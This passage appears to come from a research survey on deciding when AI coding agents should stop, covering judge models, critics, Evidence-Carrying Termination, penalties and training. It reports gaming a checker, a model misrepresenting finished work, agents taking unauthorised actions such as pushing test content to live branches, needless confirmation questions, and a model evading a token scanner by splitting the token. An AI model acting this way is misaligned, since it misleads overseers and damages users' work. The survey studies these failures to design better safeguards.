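The coding agent changes the entries itself, though, so the list divides one large completion claim into 200 small ones. If, for illustration, the agent had a 1% chance of wrongly marking each feature as passing, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be $1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$. The list also omits any feature that the first agent didn't think of.

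### A second model as judge

Claude Code's `/goal` command gives the decision to a second model. The user types a condition, and Claude starts working on it. After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which is Claude Haiku by default. This judge returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- Not yet met: Claude starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
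- Met: the goal ends, and the harness records it as achieved.
- Impossible: the goal ends, and the harness records it as failed.

Without the third verdict, a judge would have to either keep an agent working on a task that can't be done or falsely approve it as finished.

The judge can't run commands or read files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate. The judge can read the login test's result if Claude runs the test, but it can't check the claim if Claude only writes that the test passed. Such claims strongly influenced the small decision models described earlier, but Anthropic doesn't report in its guide how often they mislead this judge.

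A goal doesn't give Claude any new permissions. In manual mode, Claude still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow. The user can switch on automatic approval to let the goal run unattended.

In Codex's version of the command, the working model judges whether its own work is complete. The goal text serves as both the prompt and the completion criteria, and Codex stops when it is confident that it has met them. Willison notes that the loop also ends when a token budget runs out, and that it works mainly through prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. Vaughan describes a completion audit meant to keep Codex from declaring a 47-component migration finished after 30 components. In an email to VentureBeat, Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr said the two companies released the same command days apart but disagreed about who should declare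 the work done. He prefers a separate judge because "you can't trust a model to judge its own homework".

A separate judge can be lenient too. In early runs of the game-maker harness, Anthropic's evaluator found real problems, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer repeatedly had to read its logs, find verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its prompt. Unlike the `/goal` judge, this evaluator could click through the running application. When the harness later built a music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

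*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with separate judges on a larger scale. It tested seven coding models on roughly 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, and SWE-bench Verified. Some harnesses only added an instruction to verify the work, or reminders along the way. Others didn't check the work but rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to continue. In the last group, a separate critic with a fresh context ran its own checks in the agent's sandbox and reported what it found, but couldn't change the work. Costs in the table are relative to a harness with none of these additions.

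| Addition to the harness | Accuracy on Terminal-Bench (points) | Accuracy on SWE-bench (points) | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Rejected attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
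| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

The critics helped by trying cases that the agents had overlooked. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed it. A bare rejection doesn't identify a missed case. After a rejection sent as a user message, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. Unmodified agents solved 55% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of SWE-bench tasks, so many of the rejected submissions must already have been correct.

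These results favour a separate critic that can run checks. They don't show how well Claude Code's default judge works, because that judge sees only the conversation.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) replaces the judge with an ordinary program that contains no language model. In Liu's system, Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), an agent can finish only by submitting a certificate that links each part of its answer to tool results. The program then checks the certificate.

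The program compares the certificate with two other records. One is a contract, which the agent doesn't write. It lists the required parts of the answer, the calculations the agent may use, and the entities and dates that the evidence has to cover. The other is a ledger with a receipt for every tool call, which records where a value came from, whether the call succeeded and what it covered. The certificate identifies the task and the ledger by digests, short fingerprints that change if the content does. It then makes claims of the form

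$$(\text{slot},\ \text{value},\ \text{evidence IDs},\ \text{transform}).$$

A slot is a required part of the answer, and a transform is the calculation that produced its value. Suppose a user asks how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. Receipt 4 gives 8,300 for March and receipt 7 gives 9,500 for April, so the agent claims (increase, 1,200, receipts 4 and 7, difference). The program then takes these steps:

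1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It confirms that every required slot has a claim and that there are no forbidden extras.
3. It confirms that receipts 4 and 7 exist and that both calls succeeded and passed validation.
4. It confirms that they cover the right shop and the right months.
5. It confirms that the contract allows a difference here.
6. It replays the calculation, $9{,}500-8{,}300$, and compares the result with the claimed 1,200.

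If any step fails, the program returns "continue" with a code that gives the reason. An agent that claimed 1,500 would fail the replay, and one that cited the figure for May would fail the scope check.

Liu first tested ECT on 288 saved situations in which completing the task would have been wrong. ECT allowed none of these completions, while the main comparison, a critic from existing agent software, allowed 252. The test favored ECT because Liu had designed the faults to match the certificate's requirements. The critic was also a weak comparison, since it allowed as many wrong completions as a rule that accepted any declaration of completion.

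The second study is more informative because the agents could continue after a refusal. The main analysis covers 22 new tasks. Each task had two starting points, one with all the evidence already collected and one with some missing, and Liu ran every combination three times. The controller in the table is the original critic plus the surrounding software, which can try once to recover when the agent is stuck. The full-trace critic is a language model that reads the whole record of the run.

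| Method | Premature unsupported stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Sent back despite complete evidence (of 66 complete starts) | Supported completions (of 132 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Full-trace critic | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 |

ECT eliminated premature unsupported stops without reducing completions. It had slightly more completions than the controller, but the 95% interval for the difference is 0 to 9 percentage points, so the safer reading is that ECT did no worse. The full-trace critic's results show why evaluations need to count both premature stops and unnecessary continuation. The critic prevented more than half of the controller's premature stops, but it also sent agents back to work in almost a third of the runs where they already had everything they needed, and it had the fewest completions.

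A refusal doesn't get the missing work done, and the other 35 ECT runs ended without a supported completion. ECT also used about 0.9 more turns and 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

The tasks were synthetic questions about generated data, and every answer could be recomputed with a short list of permitted operations. In a coding task, a certificate could link the claim "the login test passes" to the receipt for a test run, if the contract also required the run to come after the last edit. Nothing comparable exists for the claim "the new code is easy to maintain". Liu also stresses that ECT depends on the contract and the software that records the receipts. If the contract leaves out a requirement, an agent can ignore it and still produce a valid certificate.

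### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for two common checks. The agents worked in copies of business services such as Linear, which tracks projects, and Box, which stores files. One check was a program that a model had written in advance, and the other was a model that inspected each result directly. When both checks used DeepSeek Flash and were applied to the same results from 36 tasks, their errors were nearly opposite.

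| Check | Faulty work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | 3.5% | 22.2% |
| Model judging afresh | 31.7% | 1.4% |

Which of the two helps more depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let $p$ be the probability that the work is right when the agent first tries to stop, $a$ the share of faulty work that the check accepts and $r$ the share of correct work that it rejects. As before, another round of work repairs a wrong result with probability $q$ and breaks a correct one with probability $d$. Adding one check then changes the probability of a correct result by

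$$(1-p)(1-a)\,q-p\,r\,d.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 50% and $d$ is 20%. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the program raises accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the model raises it by 10.0. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, the model still adds 1.4 points, but the program lowers accuracy by 1.8 because most of the work it rejects is correct. Strict checks can therefore become harmful as agents improve. Anthropic noticed a milder version of this when it switched its harness from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could do reliably by itself.

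Ning and colleagues observed the damage in one task. An agent correctly assigned work to the current Backend team, but the checking program still looked for an old team and rejected the result without giving a reason. The agent then moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted them.

Such failures came almost entirely from faulty programs. Ning and colleagues tested 44 pairings of a program with an agent's run and restarted each run from two saved points. When the program judged every test case for the current data correctly, the agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of 33 pairings. When the program made any error, the agent did so in only 1 of 11. The faulty programs also blocked 17 results, 13 of which were correct.

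The best results came from the simplest policy, in which the harness sent the agent two instructions to finish the original request while preserving completed work, and gave no verdict. When agents restarted from partly finished work, this policy produced 42 correct results out of 44, compared with 41 for the model judge and 33 for the checking programs. With either check, the agent learned only that its work hadn't been accepted. Specific feedback, like that from Zhang and colleagues' critics, might have worked better.

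### When a check encourages overreach

Most completion checks guard only against premature stopping ($T<t^*$) and don't test whether the agent stayed within $A$. Suppose the login test needs a database password that the agent doesn't have. With no check, the agent might stop and say so. A script that accepts only a passing test would reject that honest report every time, so the agent would either use up its budget or find a password somewhere.

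A check can also damage finished work. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to set up a server that publishes several branches of a repository. When the harness prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work, the model tested the server by pushing test content to the live branches, left that content there, and failed the task. In a run without the recheck, it restored the branches and passed.

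Feedback from an evaluator can also enlarge the goal. In Anthropic's experiments with web design, the work tended to become more complex with each round of criticism. When asked for a Dutch art museum's website, the generator had a clean, polished page by the ninth round, but in the tenth it scrapped the page and built a 3D gallery with doorways between the rooms. The engineer had asked for originality and was impressed, but the gallery might not have suited someone who wanted opening hours and a ticket link.

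The remedy is to check all three parts of the criterion. The script for the login test should fail the run if a test file has changed, and it should also let the agent stop with a well-supported report of an obstacle. A harness could recognise such a report with a rule like the one Chen and colleagues use to score ImpasseBench, which requires the report to state the obstacle as a fact and include a piece of evidence from the run's own tool results. The rule matches words, so it can't verify everything the agent writes, but it would catch an agent that invented an obstacle.

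Even a complete check at the end of a run comes too late for actions that can't be undone. A script can detect a changed file and prompt the agent to restore it, but it can't recall a published release. Limits on irreversible actions have to be in the agent's permissions, where the harness can enforce them before the agent acts.

None of these comparisons counts both premature stops and overreach in the same runs. *Termination Lag* recommends recording when an agent's work first becomes correct and whether it stays correct until the run ends. Researchers could add a list of unauthorised actions for each task, as AuthorizationBench does, and run the same tasks with no check, with a script and with a critic. They would then know how many extra unauthorised actions each check causes for every premature stop it prevents.

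### Work with no checkable end

Brownell thinks goal loops suit work with a verifiable end, such as migrations and broken test suites, and that people should make the decision when a task needs design judgment. Anthropic's web design experiments partly automated that decision. Instead of asking whether a page is beautiful, the engineer used four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. Over 5 to 15 rounds, scores generally rose and then levelled off.

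The scores didn't identify the best place to stop, since the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the results in unexpected ways, such as when a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. When the harness built its music program, the evaluator couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear.

For this kind of work, the user can define the endpoint as a handover instead of a standard of quality. They might ask for three drafts of a page within two hours, with every version saved and nothing published. A script can check all of these conditions, but not whether the drafts are good. The user can then choose any draft, including an early one, or ask for more.

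## Training models to stop where the user asked

A harness can reject a false claim that a task is finished, but some unwanted actions happen before any check runs. Developers therefore also try to train models to recognize the endpoint the user requested and do only what they are authorized to do. Developers first have to decide what a model should do when it has finished or isn't sure.

### What developers want

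OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires an assistant on a long task to work within a scope shared with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the reservations, and asks whether this is right.

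The assistant then has to stay within the scope, even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If the task doesn't fit the scope, or a broader one would give a much better result, the assistant should ask the user. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope.

In the notation used earlier, a scope specifies $A$ and puts an upper limit on $T$, but it may leave $t^*$ vague. An assistant allowed to edit code until 6 pm could fix a bug at 2 pm and spend four hours polishing the code. OpenAI's rule on side effects discourages this. Under the rule, the model should tailor its actions narrowly to the objective, and even generating tokens counts as a possible use of the user's time and money.

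If a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. For example, someone who pastes in code and failing tests without comment probably wants a fix. But the model should never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require, so it can advise a user about a difficult colleague but mustn't message the colleague.

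OpenAI published a newer edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. These include most cases where the user hasn't said where to stop. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

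Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to its predecessor overall, but a few changes are relevant to when an agent should stop. Under one new passage, a model may help users reflect on a choice, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An agent that expects the user to want a release can therefore suggest one, but it can't publish based on that expectation alone. The rule on side effects also moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can override it explicitly. This may change little in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects.

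Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. A request to fix a failing test, with no mention of committing the change, is one such case.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action. A rule can require approval before any release, and compliance is easy to check. A character-based approach relies more on the model to recognise that the release isn't its decision, which may work better where nobody wrote a rule. The difference is one of emphasis, since OpenAI also asks for judgment and Anthropic's suggested prompts include firm rules about pushing code.

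Writing down a norm doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, KIberblick, 2026).

### Demonstrations and paired requests

The simplest training data would be demonstrations that end where the user asked. One long run could supply several. For example, if an agent fixes a failing test, commits the change, opens a pull request and publishes a release, researchers could cut the run after each step and pair each version with a request for the work up to that point.

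The researchers would have to write a new final message for each shortened run and rewrite any reasoning that revealed the original ending. Otherwise, if the agent had planned a release from the start, a version that stopped at the passing test would show it abandoning its plan for no reason. The training loss would also have to cover the stop signal, as the experiment with end-of-sequence tokens showed.

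Training on paired requests would give the model a stronger signal to use the wording of the request. Two examples could share the same transcript up to the passing test, with one request ending "and leave it uncommitted" and the other "and commit the fix". The correct next output is a final message in the first and a commit in the second. A model that ignored the wording could do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for an average loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ on that decision. In an ordinary collection where 90% of runs went on to a commit, a model could ignore the wording and still get an average loss of 0.33, so using the wording would reduce the loss by less.

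Vague requests are harder to label because the right stopping point for a request like "fix the failing test" depends on the user. Developers could infer the label from what the user did next, such as undoing the agent's commit or asking for a pull request. This would also capture habits that the request doesn't mention, such as always committing by hand.

Liu and Gottron, in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, describe a related method called CaRT. It automatically labels existing reasoning data according to whether the model has enough information, then fine-tunes the model to stop asking questions and act once it does. The researchers tried it in simulated medical conversations, where stopping too early can mean a diagnosis based on incomplete data. They say CaRT enables models to find the right stopping point, but give no figures. CaRT also trains models to recognize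 when to stop asking questions rather than when a task is finished, so it doesn't test either kind of data proposed above.

### Charging for unrequested changes

Reinforcement learning could subtract a penalty $c$ from the reward for each detected change outside $A$. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, an unauthorised shortcut raises the chance of success by $g$, and the grader detects the shortcut with probability $d$. The shortcut stops being worthwhile only when $dc>g$. If it raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% and the grader catches half of such shortcuts, the penalty has to exceed 0.6.

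Each training task would need a list of authorised changes, a comparison of the files before and after the run, and a log of tool calls to show actions that don't change files. OverEager-Bench already has all three for evaluation. But developers who trained on its scenarios would need new scenarios to test whether the model had learned a general habit.

A penalty for detected changes could also teach a model to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that after a scanner blocked an authentication token, its long-running internal model got past the scanner by splitting the token into two obfuscated fragments and reassembling them when the program ran. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to a training penalty, but the case shows that a capable model can find ways around a detector.

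If the penalty is too high, the safest policy is to do nothing. To guard against this, OpenAI places a user's changes in the workspace in one of its evaluations and measures both whether the model avoids overwriting them and whether it completes a difficult task. OpenAI previously used extra prompts to keep models cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance alone and matched it on the combined measure.

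Training apparently replaced a prompt for this one limit, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it used demonstrations, rewards or both. The model's caution didn't clearly extend to other limits, since GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work. A reward that penalises only overwriting files may therefore do little to prevent an unwanted release.

The image-editing experiment described earlier penalized working past the endpoint, but it also added a bonus for stopping, so it doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone.

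### Rewarding accurate completion claims

An outcome reward ignores whether the agent's final message is true. A second term could change that. Let $y$ be 1 if the work is correct and 0 otherwise, and let the agent earn a bonus $\beta$ when its claim matches $y$:

$$R=y+\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{claim matches } y].$$

A broken fix would then score $\beta$ if the agent admitted the problem and 0 if it announced success. Most coding environments already have the tests that determine $y$, so the only new data needed is a reliable label for whether the agent reported success or failure in its final message.

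The bonus mustn't be too large, because an agent can always earn it by doing nothing and honestly reporting failure. Suppose an attempt has a probability $p$ of success, and the agent makes whichever claim is more likely to be true. The attempt earns $p+\beta\max(p,1-p)$ on average, while doing nothing earns $\beta$. If effort isn't penalized, the attempt is always better as long as $\beta$ is below 1, the reward for success.

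An agent that maximised this reward would claim success whenever it was more than 50% sure, which is a low threshold for a user who can't check. It would be more informative to ask the agent for its probability of success, $r$, and subtract $(r-y)^2$ from the reward. The agent then minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual confidence. For example, an agent that is 70% sure loses 0.21 on average if it reports 70%, and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

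OpenAI reports some improvement in how accurately its models describe their work, but doesn't say what caused it. When it simulated ChatGPT conversations before release, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a loose significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many behaviours at once, so the estimate is uncertain. Sol also promised less often to keep working or monitoring something after its turn ended when it had no tool for doing so.

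In tests with broken tools, Sol's reasoning sometimes included a plan to be transparent, but its message to the user then presented unverified work as completed. A reward for accurate claims would therefore have to grade that message rather than the plan in the reasoning.

### Learning when to stop reasoning

Another approach is to leave the agent unchanged and train a separate, much smaller component to stop it. Oh and Lee (2026) present one such component, StreamStop, in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*. StreamStop decides when an agent has reasoned enough to take its next action, but not whether the task is complete.

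The researchers tested it in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, where agents carry out science tasks through text commands. Before each action, the agent writes out its reasoning. A small language model reads this text in chunks of 16 tokens, and a stopping head (a network with about 263,000 parameters) decides whether to wait for more text or stop the reasoning. Once stopped, the agent must act on what it has written so far.

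To train the head, Oh and Lee let the agent finish its reasoning and recorded the action it took. They then cut the same reasoning off at earlier checkpoints and made the agent choose an action at each one. The label $y_t$ is 1 if the action at checkpoint $t$ is valid and matches the action after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This produced about 2.1 million actions chosen from partial reasoning.

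Let $p_t$ be the probability that the head stops at checkpoint $t$ if it gets that far. To stop there first, it has to wait at every earlier checkpoint, so the probability of first stopping at $t$ is

$$q_t=p_t\prod_{j<t}(1-p_j).$$

The expected return adds up the value of every possible stopping point:

$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T}q_t\,\gamma^t y_t,$$

where $T$ is now the final checkpoint, at which the head has to stop, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later stops worth less. The example below uses invented probabilities and $\gamma=0.99$.

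| Checkpoint | $p_t$ | $q_t$ | $y_t$ | Contribution to $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 27.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 37.8% | 1 | 0.370 |
| 3 (final) | 100% | 25.2% | 1 | 0.245 |

The total is 0.615. A head that always stopped at checkpoint 2 would score 0.980, so training would lower the first two stopping probabilities and raise the third. Since the labels give the result of stopping at each point, the researchers can compute the expected return exactly instead of sampling stops.

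With a discount of $\gamma=0.99$, waiting another ten checkpoints (160 tokens) is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a matching action by at least 10.6% in relative terms, such as from 80% to 88.5%. The head receives $\gamma$ as an input, so developers can change the discount without retraining the head.

The table compares full reasoning with StreamStop at this discount. Outsiders can't see Gemini's internal reasoning, so the researchers had Gemini write an explicit plan and shortened that instead.

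| Environment and model | Success, full reasoning | Success, StreamStop | Tokens per episode, full reasoning | Tokens per episode, StreamStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 42.8% | 5,945 | 3,464 |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5% | 36.3% | 5,374 | 3,263 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1% | 49.2% | 45,380 | 21,665 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% | 46.1% | 10,980 | 8,977 |

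With Qwen in WebShop, StreamStop used 42% fewer reasoning tokens at almost the same success rate. A fixed limit that used about as many tokens as StreamStop (3,348) succeeded in only 39.0% of episodes. StreamStop didn't have this advantage with the same model in ScienceWorld, where a fixed limit reached 50.1% with 12,562 tokens, compared with StreamStop's 21,665.

In one recorded decision, a shopping agent reasoned for 2,271 tokens before choosing to inspect a hoodie. StreamStop would have stopped it after 224 tokens with the same choice. Rules that stopped at 352 or 448 tokens would have interrupted the agent while it was considering the next page of results, and it would have gone there instead. More reasoning doesn't steadily bring an agent closer to its final choice, which is why a learned stopping rule can beat a fixed limit.

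But the head is trained on labels that record whether it matched the agent's eventual choice, not whether that choice was right. If full reasoning would have led the agent to declare an unfinished task complete, a head that worked perfectly would lead it to make the same mistake sooner.

### Learning when to end the task

The same mathematics could apply to whole tasks with different labels. A checkpoint would follow each tool call, and $y_t$ would be 1 if stopping there left the work at the requested endpoint with nothing unauthorised done. Suppose a run edits the code, passes the test and then commits the fix. Its labels would be 0, 1, 0 if the user wanted only a passing test, and 0, 0, 1 if the user wanted a commit. The head's prediction would therefore have to depend on the request as well as the state of the code.

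Recorded runs could supply part of this data. Silva and colleagues have already tested the code after every edit in thousands of runs, though passing tests don't show which endpoint the user wanted. Runs that never reach the endpoint would also need some credit for stopping with an honest report. Otherwise every label in those runs would be 0, and the head would learn nothing about when to give up.

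*Before the Rollout Ends* presents CER, a method in which a judge model predicts the final reward of an unfinished coding run. The judge uses criteria such as whether the agent found the relevant code or checked for regressions after an edit. When an agent explores several continuations, CER keeps the promising ones and ends the weak ones. It doesn't teach the agent to recognise that its work is done.

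CER can also replace the final tests during reinforcement learning. Each training run ended after a fixed number of turns, and the model learned from the predicted reward. It solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on complete runs, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. However, an agent whose training runs end at a cutoff gets little practice deciding when to stop, so developers who use this method may need to train that decision separately.

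### Training a model to remember its instructions

To stop where the user asked, an agent has to keep track of the instruction as it works. OpenAI found that training its long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs.

The company devotes a single sentence to this result. It doesn't describe the training tasks, explain how it measured alignment, or say how much longer the model stayed aligned. It also doesn't say whether the model had lost instructions when older messages disappeared from the context or had ignored text that was still there, two problems that may need different training.

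OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since the model returned to limited internal use. This doesn't show how much the memory training helped, because OpenAI had also added new evaluations and a monitor that can pause a run. Its replay of earlier incidents tested the monitoring system, not the memory training by itself.

A public experiment could give an agent a limit at the start of a task, such as "don't publish anything", then hours of unrelated work, and then an easy opportunity to publish. Researchers could train one copy of the model on many such tasks and another on equally long tasks without early limits. They could then test both copies with new kinds of limits, varying how much work comes between the limit and the opportunity to break it. The results would show whether the first copy had learned to retain instructions or only to avoid publishing.

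### When a question is worth asking

A model can avoid most overreach by asking the user before every step, but then it isn't much use. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI counts such questions as task avoidance if the task is already actionable and no policy or ambiguity requires them. OpenAI uses these cases to test whether a monitor can detect this avoidance from the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't show how often agents avoid tasks this way.

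The boundary isn't always clear. In an example from the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved reply, the assistant proposes showing a list first and archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Although the user explicitly requested the deletions, OpenAI counts starting without confirmation as a violation because a mistake could be hard to undo. A user who meant exactly what they wrote might still find the question needless.

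Unnecessary questions also make the necessary ones less effective. OpenAI warns that constant confirmations can train users to approve everything automatically. Suppose the user doesn't want an action with probability $u$, undoing it costs $H$ minutes, and a question takes $a$ minutes. If the user reads the question properly with probability $r$ and otherwise approves it, asking costs $a+u(1-r)H$ on average, while acting costs $uH$. Asking is better when

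$$a<u\,r\,H.$$

The table uses invented numbers to show the expected time lost, in minutes, for three actions. Each action has a 10% chance of being unwanted, and each question takes two minutes.

| Action | Cost if unwanted | Act without asking | Ask a user who reads 90% of questions | Ask a user who reads 40% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local commit | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Pull request | 30 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
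| Published release | 600 | 60.0 | 8.0 | 38.0 |

The agent should commit without asking and always ask before a release. Whether it should ask about the pull request depends on how often the user still reads its questions. If dozens of requests to approve commits have lowered the share of questions the user reads from 90% to 40%, asking about the pull request is no longer worthwhile, and asking about the release prevents much less harm. An agent that asks about everything can therefore cause more damage than one that asks only about serious decisions.

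How much a question delays the work also depends on when the agent asks it. A question halfway through an overnight run may leave the agent idle until morning. If the agent finishes the authorised work before asking, the user wakes up to a passing test and one decision to make about the release.

To learn this balance, an agent needs training tasks in which a simulated user answers questions and each question carries a small penalty. The penalty should vary by product, since some users can answer immediately and others leave the agent to work overnight. For computer use, OpenAI trains its models to follow both its own policy on high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can write. Like the adjustable discount in StreamStop, this lets developers change how cautious an agent is without retraining it.
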